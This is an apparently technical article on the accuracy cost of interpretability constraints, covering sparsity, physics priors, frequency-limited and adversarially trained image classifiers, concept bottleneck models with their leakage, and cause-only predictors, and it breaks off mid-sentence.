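# What interpretability constraints cost in accuracy and generalisation: sparsity penalties and physics-based architectures

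## How a limit on what a model can learn changes its error

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its predictions. An ante-hoc constraint is a limit on what a model can learn, set before or during training so that people can understand the result. A post-hoc explanation describes how a finished model behaves, without changing its training. For example, a hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month could fit a score that uses five entries from the patient's record. It could instead train a large neural network on the whole record, then run a second program that estimates how much each entry influenced a given prediction.

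Post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, points out that many such methods work on any model, so there is no trade-off with accuracy and the concern is instead whether the explanation is reliable. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a network can combine its inputs in infinitely many ways that give almost identical predictions. A table of input scores therefore need not match the mechanism the network uses. With an ante-hoc constraint, the reader inspects the model itself, and the concern is accuracy. The constraint may rule out the pattern that predicts the outcome, but it may also rule out many patterns that are only noise.

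Both effects arise because a constraint shrinks the model's hypothesis class, the set of all functions it could represent. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses interpretability as a constraint of this kind. The paper does not define interpretability, because there is no agreed definition. It assumes only that someone with a given task and audience in mind can sort the functions in a class into interpretable and uninterpretable without looking at the training data. It then examines what happens when a learner must choose from the interpretable functions.

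### The main forms of constraint

The hospital's five-entry score limits the number of features, the inputs a model may use. A designer can also limit the weights inside a model. In a network with a million connections, the designer might let only a thousand have nonzero weights, few enough for a patient reader to trace. Both limits are kinds of sparsity, in which most weights, features or activations (the internal signals of a network) are exactly zero.

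A different kind of limit allows a model to predict only from named concepts. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model recognises apples using only two intermediate scores, "round" and "small". It cannot use texture, even if texture would also help to tell an apple from a ball.

Other constraints, called physics priors, build existing knowledge about the world into a model as a law, a symmetry or a known direction of effect. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (Kriuk, 2026) gives an example of a known direction of effect, or monotone constraint, in which predicted fire severity should never fall as temperature rises, other things equal. A conservation law might require that all the rain entering a catchment in a river model flows out, evaporates or stays in storage. A symmetry constraint makes the model give the same answer, or a suitably altered one, when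 the input changes in a specified way.

A symmetry constraint can also be wrong for the task. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives the example of a digit reader whose answer cannot change when the image is turned by 180 degrees. This constraint suits 0 and 8, which look the same upside down, but not 6 and 9. If all ten digits are equally common and an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9, the model must give 6 and 9 the same label. It therefore gets half of them wrong, or one digit in ten overall, however much data it is trained on.

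### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is built into the model, so training cannot break it. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces), so the model can break it, but doing so raises the loss. For the fire model, the hard version rejects every candidate rule in which more heat lowers severity. The soft version allows such rules but adds a penalty to the loss each time more heat lowers severity.

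*CAffNet* (2026) notes that penalties don't guarantee that the finished model will satisfy the constraint. In controlled experiments, Barbiero and colleagues found that constraints placed in the loss held only approximately, and only on data like the training data, while constraints built into the architecture held on every input.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, nevertheless argues for soft constraints. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, has a hard constraint that makes it treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image. If the data obey that symmetry only roughly, a hard constraint prevents the model from learning the exceptions, whereas a soft constraint, which only favours symmetry, lets the model learn them when the evidence is strong. Wilson tested the general idea by fitting polynomials of order 2, order 15, and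 order 15 with a penalty that was larger for higher powers of x. Across three problems of different complexity, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two at every sample size.

That is a good argument about accuracy but a weaker one about understanding, because a reader who knows only that a model mostly conserves water cannot tell whether it does so in a particular case.

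### The price of a constraint and the three parts of error

The price of a constraint is the error of the best constrained model minus the error of the best unconstrained model, on a stated measure and test. The word has some history: Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, used it for the predictive accuracy that a more interpretable model gives up. Kriuk writes the definition as

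price = R\*(constrained class) − R\*(full class),

where R\* is the lowest error that any member of a class attains. In this ideal form the price is never negative, because every constrained function is also a member of the full class.

Experiments compare two trained models, and their figures need more careful interpretation. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports an experiment on allocating kidneys from deceased donors. A system that used readable rules to decide on 93.5% of the organs had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, an opaque ensemble of decision trees. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from kidneys that only one of the system's two rule models could certify, which made up 14.2% of the test set.

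A measured price can also come out negative. To see how, one has to take the error apart. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split a model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible predictor, as follows:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error remains because the hypothesis class does not contain the right function. Estimation error comes from using limited, noisy data to choose a function within the class. Optimisation error comes from training that fails to find the best function in the class. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, apply the same split to current neural networks. They note that many analyses set optimisation error to zero by assuming perfect training, so the guarantees from those analyses may not hold for a network trained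 in practice.

A constraint can raise approximation error or leave it unchanged, but it cannot lower it, because the larger class contains every function in the smaller one. Many problems have a set of models that predict almost equally well, and Fazelpour argues that whether a constraint reduces accuracy depends on whether any model in that set satisfies it. The claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth rests largely on problems where at least one does. Where none does, the rise in error can be very large. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories and forced one of them to predict each next word or word fragment from 623 named concepts alone. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was more than ten times that of an unconstrained model of similar size.

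Limiting what a model can learn usually lowers its estimation error, because a smaller class of functions has fewer members that match the noise in a sample by chance. For classifiers, learning theorists measure this capacity to fit noise by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. The largest gap between sample error and true error scales roughly with the square root of the ratio of VC dimension to sample size, and restricting a class never raises its VC dimension.

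This argument concerns the worst case, so its conclusion usually holds, but not always. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that larger neural networks can have both lower approximation error and lower estimation error. Wilson explains such results by proposing that large networks have a soft preference for simple functions. If so, the size of the class is a poor guide to which function training will select from it.

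A constraint can raise or lower optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet's table shows how each part of the error responds to a larger model class, and optimisation error is the only part with no direction given. A constraint can make training easier. For example, if a model is restricted to weighted sums of its inputs and the loss is convex, the loss has a single minimum that standard methods find reliably, a guarantee that deep networks lack.

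A constraint can also make training computationally infeasible. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. These rules are short and readable, but no fast algorithm can learn them in this form in general, even when a perfect rule exists, unless two classes of computational problem known as RP and NP are equal. Most computer scientists doubt that they are. Every such rule can be rewritten as one long list of three-way alternatives ("u or v or w", and so on) that must all hold, and a fast algorithm can learn a list of this kind. However, the learner then needs on the order of n³ examples instead of n, where n is the number of conditions, and few people would want to read the result.

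### When a trade-off appears

Apart from any effect on optimisation, a constraint reduces accuracy if it raises approximation error by more than it lowers estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues work through the cases.

If the sample is far larger than the VC dimension of the full model class, estimation error is close to zero with or without the constraint. The constraint then lowers accuracy by the amount it raises approximation error. This increase is negligible if the constraint suits the problem, but otherwise more data will not remove it.

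With a moderate sample, the constraint may remove more error than it adds, and the interpretable model then predicts better than the unrestricted one. This would explain why some reports find that interpretable models outperform opaque ones while others find a clear loss, since the reports could involve different combinations of model class and sample size. Even with a moderate sample, however, the constraint may not improve accuracy, because a model class that is very large in theory may behave like a small one on the inputs that actually occur, leaving little estimation error to remove.

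A constraint that reduces a class's capacity can still raise the bound on its estimation error if it excludes every nearly perfect function. The bound is normally proportional to √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class and m is the number of examples, but it can shrink as fast as C/m when the class contains a nearly perfect function. Suppose the full class has capacity 1,000 and contains such a function, while the constrained class has capacity 100 and does not. With 100,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for the full class and about 0.03 for the constrained one. The constrained class then has a worse bound on estimation error as well as a larger approximation error. These are upper bounds, so the true estimation errors could rank the other way, but even a tenfold cut in capacity doesn't guarantee a reduction.

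The analysis gives directions and no sizes. For sizes it helps to have a problem simple enough that every term has a formula.

### A worked example

Let the quantity to predict be sin(x) + 0.3 sin(20x), with x uniform over one period from 0 to 2π, and let each observation carry random noise of variance 1. The target is a slow wave with a fine ripple on top. The ripple is a high-frequency pattern: structure that changes over short distances in space, time or input value. (Neural networks tend to learn such patterns slowly, but the models here have no such trouble.)

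Two models fit sums of sines and cosines to the data by least squares. The restricted model can use frequencies up to 5. It has 11 coefficients, one for a constant and two for the sine and cosine at each of the five frequencies. The free model can use frequencies up to 20, so it has 41 coefficients.

The restricted model cannot represent any of the ripple, so its approximation error is the average of the squared ripple. Because the square of a sine averages one half, this error is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. More data will not reduce it. The free model can represent the target exactly, so its approximation error is zero.

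For estimation error, least squares has a convenient rule: noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of samples n. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that this holds to a close approximation when n is much larger than the number of coefficients, under mild conditions on the inputs. It holds even when the true function lies outside the class, as it does for the restricted model. Least squares has an exact solution, so optimisation error is zero. The excess errors are therefore

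restricted model: 0.045 + 11/n

free model: 41/n

and they are equal when 30/n = 0.045, at about 667 samples. Below that number the restricted model wins, although it is certain to be wrong about the ripple. Above it, the free model wins, and its lead grows towards 0.045. Mourtada also derives a sharper expression, with n − d + 1 in place of n for a model with d coefficients. Using it for both models moves the crossover to roughly 700.

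| Samples | Restricted model | Free model | Best soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 | 0.205 | 0.090 |
| 667 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| 2,000 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The last column shows the effect of a soft constraint, in which the designer fits the free model and then multiplies its 30 coefficients above frequency 5 by a number s. Setting s to 0 gives the restricted model, and setting it to 1 gives the free one. The excess error is 11/n + (1 − s)² × 0.045 + s² × 30/n, which is smallest when s = 0.045/(0.045 + 30/n). At the crossover, the best s is 1/2, which reduces the error by more than a third. Wilson's polynomials behaved the same way. However, the best s depends on the height of the ripple, which the designer does not know, so they would have to estimate s by trying several values on held-out data.

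In general, the crossover sample size is the noise variance times the number of coefficients saved, divided by the approximation error added. A ripple of height 0.1 moves it from 667 samples to 6,000. With the original ripple, noise of variance 4 moves it to 2,667. Whether the constraint reduces accuracy therefore depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is.

Whether the constraint is true matters even more. A designer who knew that the ripple had frequency 20 could allow only frequencies 1 to 5 and 20. That model has 13 coefficients and no approximation error, and it beats the free model at every sample size. Theoretical work on symmetry supports this. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) proves that when a task has a symmetry, any predictor without it has strictly higher error than its nearest symmetric counterpart. Petrache and Trivedi (2023),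 in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, extend the theory to imperfect symmetries and work out when a mismatch between model and data is harmful. A false constraint can still help. In experiments from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), models with an inaccurate symmetry often did better than models with no structure, much as the restricted model beats the free model below 667 samples.

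### Two senses of generalisation

So far, "generalisation" has meant in-distribution accuracy, which is accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data. People also use the word for accuracy under distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from the data it was trained on. The three-part split does not cover shift, because it measures every model's error on cases from the same source as the training data.

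The sine example shows how much the two senses can differ. Suppose the ripple came from a faulty sensor, and an engineer replaces the sensor after training. The target is now just sin(x). Given plenty of data, the free model has learned the ripple, so it has an excess error of 0.045. The restricted model never learned it and has almost none. The restricted model's error minus the free model's has gone from +0.045 to −0.045, although neither model changed. A shift can also increase the free model's advantage. If the ripple tripled in height instead, the restricted model's error would be 0.405 and the free model's 0.18.

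Kriuk's wildfire data show the same dependence outside a toy problem. An unconstrained model scored 0.83 on macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that weights all severity classes equally) when the test cases were a random sample, and 0.60 when they came from map squares two degrees wide that Kriuk had kept out of training. The price of the monotone constraints depended on the test as well: 0.0456 with one-degree squares and −0.0139 with ten-degree squares. The negative figure deserves little weight, because Kriuk puts the resolution of the whole procedure at 0.0220. But a price that looks real on one split and vanishes on another is partly a fact about the split. (Kriuk traces the limits on such prices to the ablation gap, the accuracy lost on removing the constrained features from the model altogether.)

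### Constraints as proxies for understanding

All these calculations measure accuracy but not understanding, for which a constraint is only a proxy. Fazelpour stresses that people usually want interpretability so that they can catch errors, justify a decision to the person it affects, or know when to overrule the model. A five-feature score does little for any of these purposes if each feature is an obscure composite. Dziugaite and colleagues add that the same function can be written in a readable form or an unreadable one, so a model's interpretability depends on how it is written down as well as on what it computes.

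Sparsity is the most widely used proxy for interpretability, but some theorists deny that understanding always requires it. Barbiero and colleagues treat it as one modelling choice among several. They set three requirements for a model to be understood by a user with limited vocabulary and time. Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, the predictions must depend only on those concepts, and the user must be able to follow how the model combines them. Sparse weights do not guarantee the first requirement because, as Barbiero and colleagues put it, they constrain "how a model computes but not what the model's components mean". However, they accept that no human can process a rule with a thousand conditions, so the third requirement still tends to impose some limit on size.

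Barbiero and colleagues go further and call the trade-off an artefact of model design. Their evidence comes from the language models trained on simple stories. Adding a channel to the concept-only design for whatever the concepts missed closed most of the perplexity gap with the unconstrained model. But the improvement depended on that channel, which has no named parts for a reader to interpret. In the best of these models, switching it off raised perplexity to about the level of the concept-only design.

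## Image classifiers limited to what people can see or name

Photographs contain patterns that help to predict what they show but are too fine for people to notice. A classifier limited to what people can see cannot use these patterns, just as the restricted model in the sine example could not represent the fine ripple. A stricter limit allows only features that people have names for, such as "curved beak".

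### Splitting an image into coarse and fine detail

A digital image is a grid of brightness values, and any grid of this kind equals a sum of striped wave patterns. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and position of each wave. Low-frequency waves have a few broad stripes and carry large shapes and shading, while high-frequency waves have many narrow stripes and carry texture, sharp edges and variation from one pixel to the next.

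Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the transform to split each image into two images that add up to the original. They arranged the waves of each image with the lowest frequency at the centre and chose a radius r. Setting every wave outside the radius to zero and reversing the transform gives a low-frequency image, which looks like a blurred copy of the original. Setting every wave inside the radius to zero instead gives a high-frequency image, which people can barely make out.

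They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Some networks trained only on low-frequency images and others only on high-frequency ones. All the tests used the original photographs.

| Radius r | Test accuracy after training on low frequencies | Test accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
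| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

A network trained on the full images reached 85.6%. The limit to low frequencies therefore lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points at r = 16 and by 24 points at r = 4, where only about 5% of the waves remain.

These losses in accuracy are partly due to a mismatch, because the test photographs contained detail that the networks had not been trained on. The mismatch affected the high-frequency networks most, and they mostly scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues conclude that low-frequency patterns generalise much better. But Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered the training and test images alike in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and got a very different result. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, networks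 achieved over 50% accuracy from high-frequency images whose content was nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixels, compared with over 30% from images blurred into globs of colour. Fine detail therefore contains much information that generalises to new photographs.

Wang and colleagues also tracked when a network learns coarse shapes and when it learns fine detail. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network already classified about 40% of the r = 4 low-frequency images correctly, and it picked up the finer detail later. The general slowness of neural networks to learn fine patterns is known as spectral bias. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that shapes no longer predicted them, the network needed 300 passes instead of 100 to fit the training set and barely learned the r = 4 images. They conjecture that coarse shapes predict the original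 labels best because people chose those labels, so learning the shapes first lowers the loss fastest. If they are right, limiting fine detail mostly removes what the network would have learned last.

A designer can impose the limit loosely by adding a penalty that steers training towards low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a model trained with such a penalty scored 78.3% on severely blurred CIFAR-10 images, while an ordinary model scored 18.6% because it had relied on detail that the blur removed.

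### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors come from patterns that do predict the label, whereas many researchers had treated them as flaws in the classifier. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays above zero even when an adversary picks the worst small change δ for every image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify ordinary images, but an invisible change can make it point to the wrong class.

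To test whether such features matter, they built two kinds of training set from CIFAR-10. For the robust set, they first used adversarial training, which alters the training images at every step to fool the network and teaches it to classify the altered versions correctly. This discourages the network from using non-robust features. For each training image, they then took an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until the adversarially trained network's internal activations matched those for the training image, and gave it the training image's label. The new image keeps the features that network uses. Its other features come from the unrelated image and should not help predict the label.

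The non-robust set did the opposite. The researchers picked a target class for each image, changed the image very slightly so that an ordinary network chose that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the result might look like a dog labelled "cat". They picked the target class at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, every dog was labelled "cat", for example, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

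The researchers trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs. Networks trained on the original images reached 95.3% accuracy, and those trained on the robust set reached 85.4%. The non-robust set gave 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, although nearly every label in it looked wrong to a person. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the two non-robust figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

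Some of the 63.3% may come from visible features. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the tiny changes, which should leave few non-robust features to learn from, the random-target set still gave 25.2%. The 43.7% is safer evidence because relying on visible features under the fixed rule would have lowered the score.

Dropping the non-robust features accounts for only about 2.3 points of the drop in accuracy from 95.3% to 85.4%. The rest, about 7.6 points, comes from rebuilding the pictures, since accuracy was already down to 87.7% when Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network in the same rebuilding procedure. Adversarial training on the original images, a more direct way to impose the limit, gave 90.8% accuracy, 4.4 points lower than ordinary training. The adversarially trained network kept 70.9% accuracy under attack, while the ordinary one fell to zero.

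Limiting a classifier to patterns people can see therefore discards features that are predictive but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that if a network relies on features that mean nothing to people, a post-hoc explanation edited to look meaningful must omit some of them. Making explanations both faithful and readable then requires a change in training, which is the argument for an ante-hoc constraint.

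However, robustness to small pixel changes is only a stand-in for what people can see. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that do not, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged. Their theory therefore does not explain every adversarial example, but this does not affect the accuracy figures.

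### When the fragile signal helps and when it hurts

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the non-robust experiment on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained only on non-robust features beat guessing on all five. On tissue slides, they reached 59.2% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes), compared with 11% for guessing.

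The researchers then compared ordinary networks with ones constrained by adversarial training, using both clean test images and copies with noise, blur, altered contrast and other corruptions. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered the score from 88.6% to 76.1% (12.5 points) for clean images but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% (20.9 points) for corrupted ones. On retinal scans, it lowered the score from 82.9% to 72.6% (10.3 points) for clean images but raised it from 27.7% to 60.9% (33.2 points) for corrupted ones.

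These figures imply that the constraint improves overall accuracy on the slides only when the share of corrupted images, p, exceeds about 37%, the solution to 12.5 × (1 − p) = 20.9 × p. On the retinal scans the threshold is 24%. A clinic with one well-kept scanner would probably have a smaller share of corrupted images than either threshold. The calculation assumes that real faults resemble the artificial corruptions in the test, and that the clinic has not added corrupted images to the training set. Mouton and colleagues did not try adding them, and they note that doing so could shrink the gap. On a fifth set, chest X-rays for pneumonia, the adversarially trained network was not the best under corruption.

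A preference for coarse patterns does not protect against every kind of shift. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks better at handling noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but worse at handling fog and loss of contrast, which mainly affect low ones. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network achieved 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that reliance on particular frequencies does little harm when new images keep the texture of the training images, but lowers accuracy when the style of depiction changes.

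Non-robust features can also mislead a network without any distribution shift. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models outperform standard ones. So although non-robust features help on average on clean images, they do harm on some of them.

### Predicting only through named concepts

Adversarial training lets a network use any robust pattern, even one people have no word for, whereas a concept bottleneck model can use only concepts that people named beforehand. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form.

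A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays can be built in two parts. Radiologists first label each training image with the grade and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The first part of the model learns to score the ten concepts from an X-ray, and the second learns to predict the grade from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can overwrite it and see how the grade changes.

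Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent scheme, the second part learns from the radiologists' concept labels. In the sequential scheme, it learns from the trained first part's scores. In the joint scheme, both parts train together on a weighted sum of concept error and grading error, so the model can adjust its concept scores to grade more accurately.

They compared these models with an unconstrained network on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (CUB). The bird models used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They measured performance on the knee X-rays by root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

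| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concepts as an extra training task, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On knees, the bottleneck models had slightly lower error than the unconstrained network, while on birds their error was 2.4 to 6.8 points higher. The bottleneck models had concept labels to learn from and the unconstrained network did not, so the network in the last row is a fairer comparison. It learned to predict the concepts as a side task but could still use anything in the image. It had the lowest error on birds, 3.7 points below the joint bottleneck. On knees, the bottleneck still did about as well as this network.

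The knee result has a likely explanation: radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the limit excludes little that matters. It also reduces estimation error. A sequential bottleneck with a quarter of the knee data did about as well as the unconstrained network with all of it. Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which the concepts and the target are noisy weighted sums of the inputs. With k concepts, d inputs, concept noise of variance σ_C² and target noise of variance σ_Y², and with plentiful data,

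excess error of bottleneck ÷ excess error of unconstrained model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 100 inputs and concept noise a quarter as large as target noise, the bound is 0.28. The bottleneck gains most when there are few concepts and people can label them more reliably than the target.

To test the models under distribution shift, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one kind of place, so a black-billed cuckoo might always be on a forest path. In testing, they reshuffled the places, so the cuckoo might be in a coffee shop. The unconstrained network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%, so the bottleneck's error rate was 14.5 percentage points lower. The bottleneck relied less on the background, a non-causal feature that predicted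 the species in training, because each concept belongs to many species. Black wings, for example, appeared against many backgrounds, so no single background predicted them well. The bottleneck still made far more errors than on ordinary photographs, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to provide the same protection.

### The floor set by an incomplete list

Suppose a model knows every concept perfectly. Its best strategy is to pick, for each combination of concept values, the class that most often has that combination. The lowest error it can reach is

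1 − average over c of the largest P(y | c),

where c is a combination of concept values and P(y | c) is the share of images with that combination that belong to class y. If two equally common sparrows have the same values for all 112 concepts, the model must get half of them wrong. This is approximation error.

Limiting a classifier to a fixed set of concepts can impose a very high minimum error, even when every concept is identified correctly. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent designs on birds and on two other image sets, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, whose concepts are visible parts of objects. On PartImageNet, which has 158 classes and 40 concepts, a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. Forty yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish a trillion classes, but these concepts are coarse parts that many classes share.

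Three of the designs pass hard concept scores, which are either yes or no, to the second part. The other three pass soft scores, which can take intermediate values.

| Accuracy in Alshami and colleagues | Hard scores | Soft scores | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

In the 2026 results, concept bottlenecks lowered accuracy by 0 to 68 points. On PartImageNet, the hard models identified the concepts with 98% accuracy but still failed at the task, as the floor predicts. On Pascal-Part, they lost 19 to 37 points even though the dataset has about four concepts for every class. Alshami and colleagues report that hard bottlenecks are also difficult to train, so some of that loss may be optimisation error.

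The soft models on PartImageNet scored about 60 points higher than the true concepts allow, so they cannot have reached that score by using the concepts as people understand them.

### Leakage through the concept scores

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information beyond whether each concept is present. Suppose a model gives "has a tail" a score of 0.97 for foxes and 0.93 for wolves. Both scores mean yes to a person, but the second part of the model can learn to use the difference to tell the animals apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to cases where the image holds information about the label that the concepts lack. Training can then lower the loss by encoding that information in the scores. Leakage can also occur when the concepts fully determine the label, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates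 with a toy task whose label is simply "concept 1 or concept 2".

A leaking model's accuracy may hardly depend on what its concepts are called. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, but hard scores reduced it to about 50%, the level of guessing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a network's internal representation of the images has d dimensions and separates the classes linearly, a number of random concepts proportional to d will very probably preserve the separation. Enough soft scores can therefore support an accurate classifier whatever their labels mean.

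Leakage recovers accuracy but weakens the explanation. This is clearest when the scores are corrected. On Koh and colleagues' knee data, replacing the two most useful scores with the true values, as a doctor might, cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model that gave little weight to concept error, such corrections made the grades slightly worse, because the second part of the model had learned to use the scores for something other than their stated meaning.

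Leakage is hard to measure. The usual measure compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models and more in soft ones. But in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest leakage predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. It scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, retraining, and checking whether accuracy drops to the level of guessing. Any accuracy above that level must come from leakage.

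### Why the bird results look so good

On birds, hard bottlenecks lost almost no accuracy in Alshami and colleagues' comparison, although hard scores should leak very little information. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) traced this to the concept labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. A crow is labelled as having black legs even if a branch hides them. A model can therefore get every concept right by recognising the species first and then filling in that species' labels. Even hard scores, which have no intermediate values, then identify the species.

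The original annotations, which describe what one person saw in each photograph, agree with the majority-vote labels for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original annotations alone, and the best identified 37.5% of the birds. A network limited to visible attributes might do better, since the annotations contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree that it could legitimately use. But 37.5% is about 35 percentage points below the accuracy of the unconstrained network in Alshami and colleagues' comparison, so the near-zero loss of accuracy on this benchmark cannot be the loss caused by reasoning from visible attributes.

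Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, to find out where the extra accuracy comes from. They trained models on the majority-vote concepts only, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores. Species accuracy was 72% when each score could depend on most of the image, 43% when it depended on a patch 33 pixels wide, 32% with 17-pixel patches and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches, because some shapes and patterns do not fit inside a small patch. Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

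Even with small patches, a score did not always come from the right part of the bird. With majority-vote labels, the models often used the head as evidence for concepts about the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good guide to the species. Labels for individual photographs made this less common.

Saralajew and colleagues also examined concept embedding models, a popular design that attaches a list of numbers to each concept and predicts from those lists. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

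Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-developed concept embedding models, that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction. Koh and colleagues had suggested an explicit version of this compromise, a side channel that carries information directly from the image to the label. It can raise accuracy above the floor, but correcting one concept then no longer has a predictable effect on the label, because the side channel may carry the same concept in another form.

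## Predictors limited to the causes of an outcome

A designer can restrict a model's inputs to the causes of an outcome, which excludes features such as the backgrounds that misled Koh and colleagues' bird classifiers. A reader can then check each input against what experts know about how the outcome arises. Supporters of this limit also expect it to help under distribution shift, because a cause should still affect the outcome in the same way when other circumstances change.

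### What the causes leave out

An effect of an outcome can predict it better than its causes do. For example, a fever, which is an effect of flu, is better evidence of flu than contact with a sick colleague, which is a possible cause. A variable that shares a cause with the outcome can also help. Smoking causes both stained fingers and lung cancer, so the stains help to predict cancer when the records leave out smoking.

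For example, suppose x1 is a cause with variance 1, the outcome is y = x1 + e, and x2 = y + u is an effect of the outcome. The noise terms e and u each have mean zero and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and of x1. The best prediction of y from the cause alone is x1. Its error is e, so its mean squared error is 1, however much data is available.

Like x1, the effect x2 is a reading of y. The two are equally noisy, and the noise in x2 is independent of e, so averaging them halves the mean squared error. The best predictor from both, (x1 + x2)/2, therefore has an error of 0.5. Limiting the predictor to causes raises the error by 0.5, all of it approximation error. A feature that shares a cause with y can reduce the error by the same amount. If e comes entirely from a hidden factor, and a feature x3 equals that factor plus independent noise of variance 1, then x1 + x3/2 also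 has an error of 0.5.

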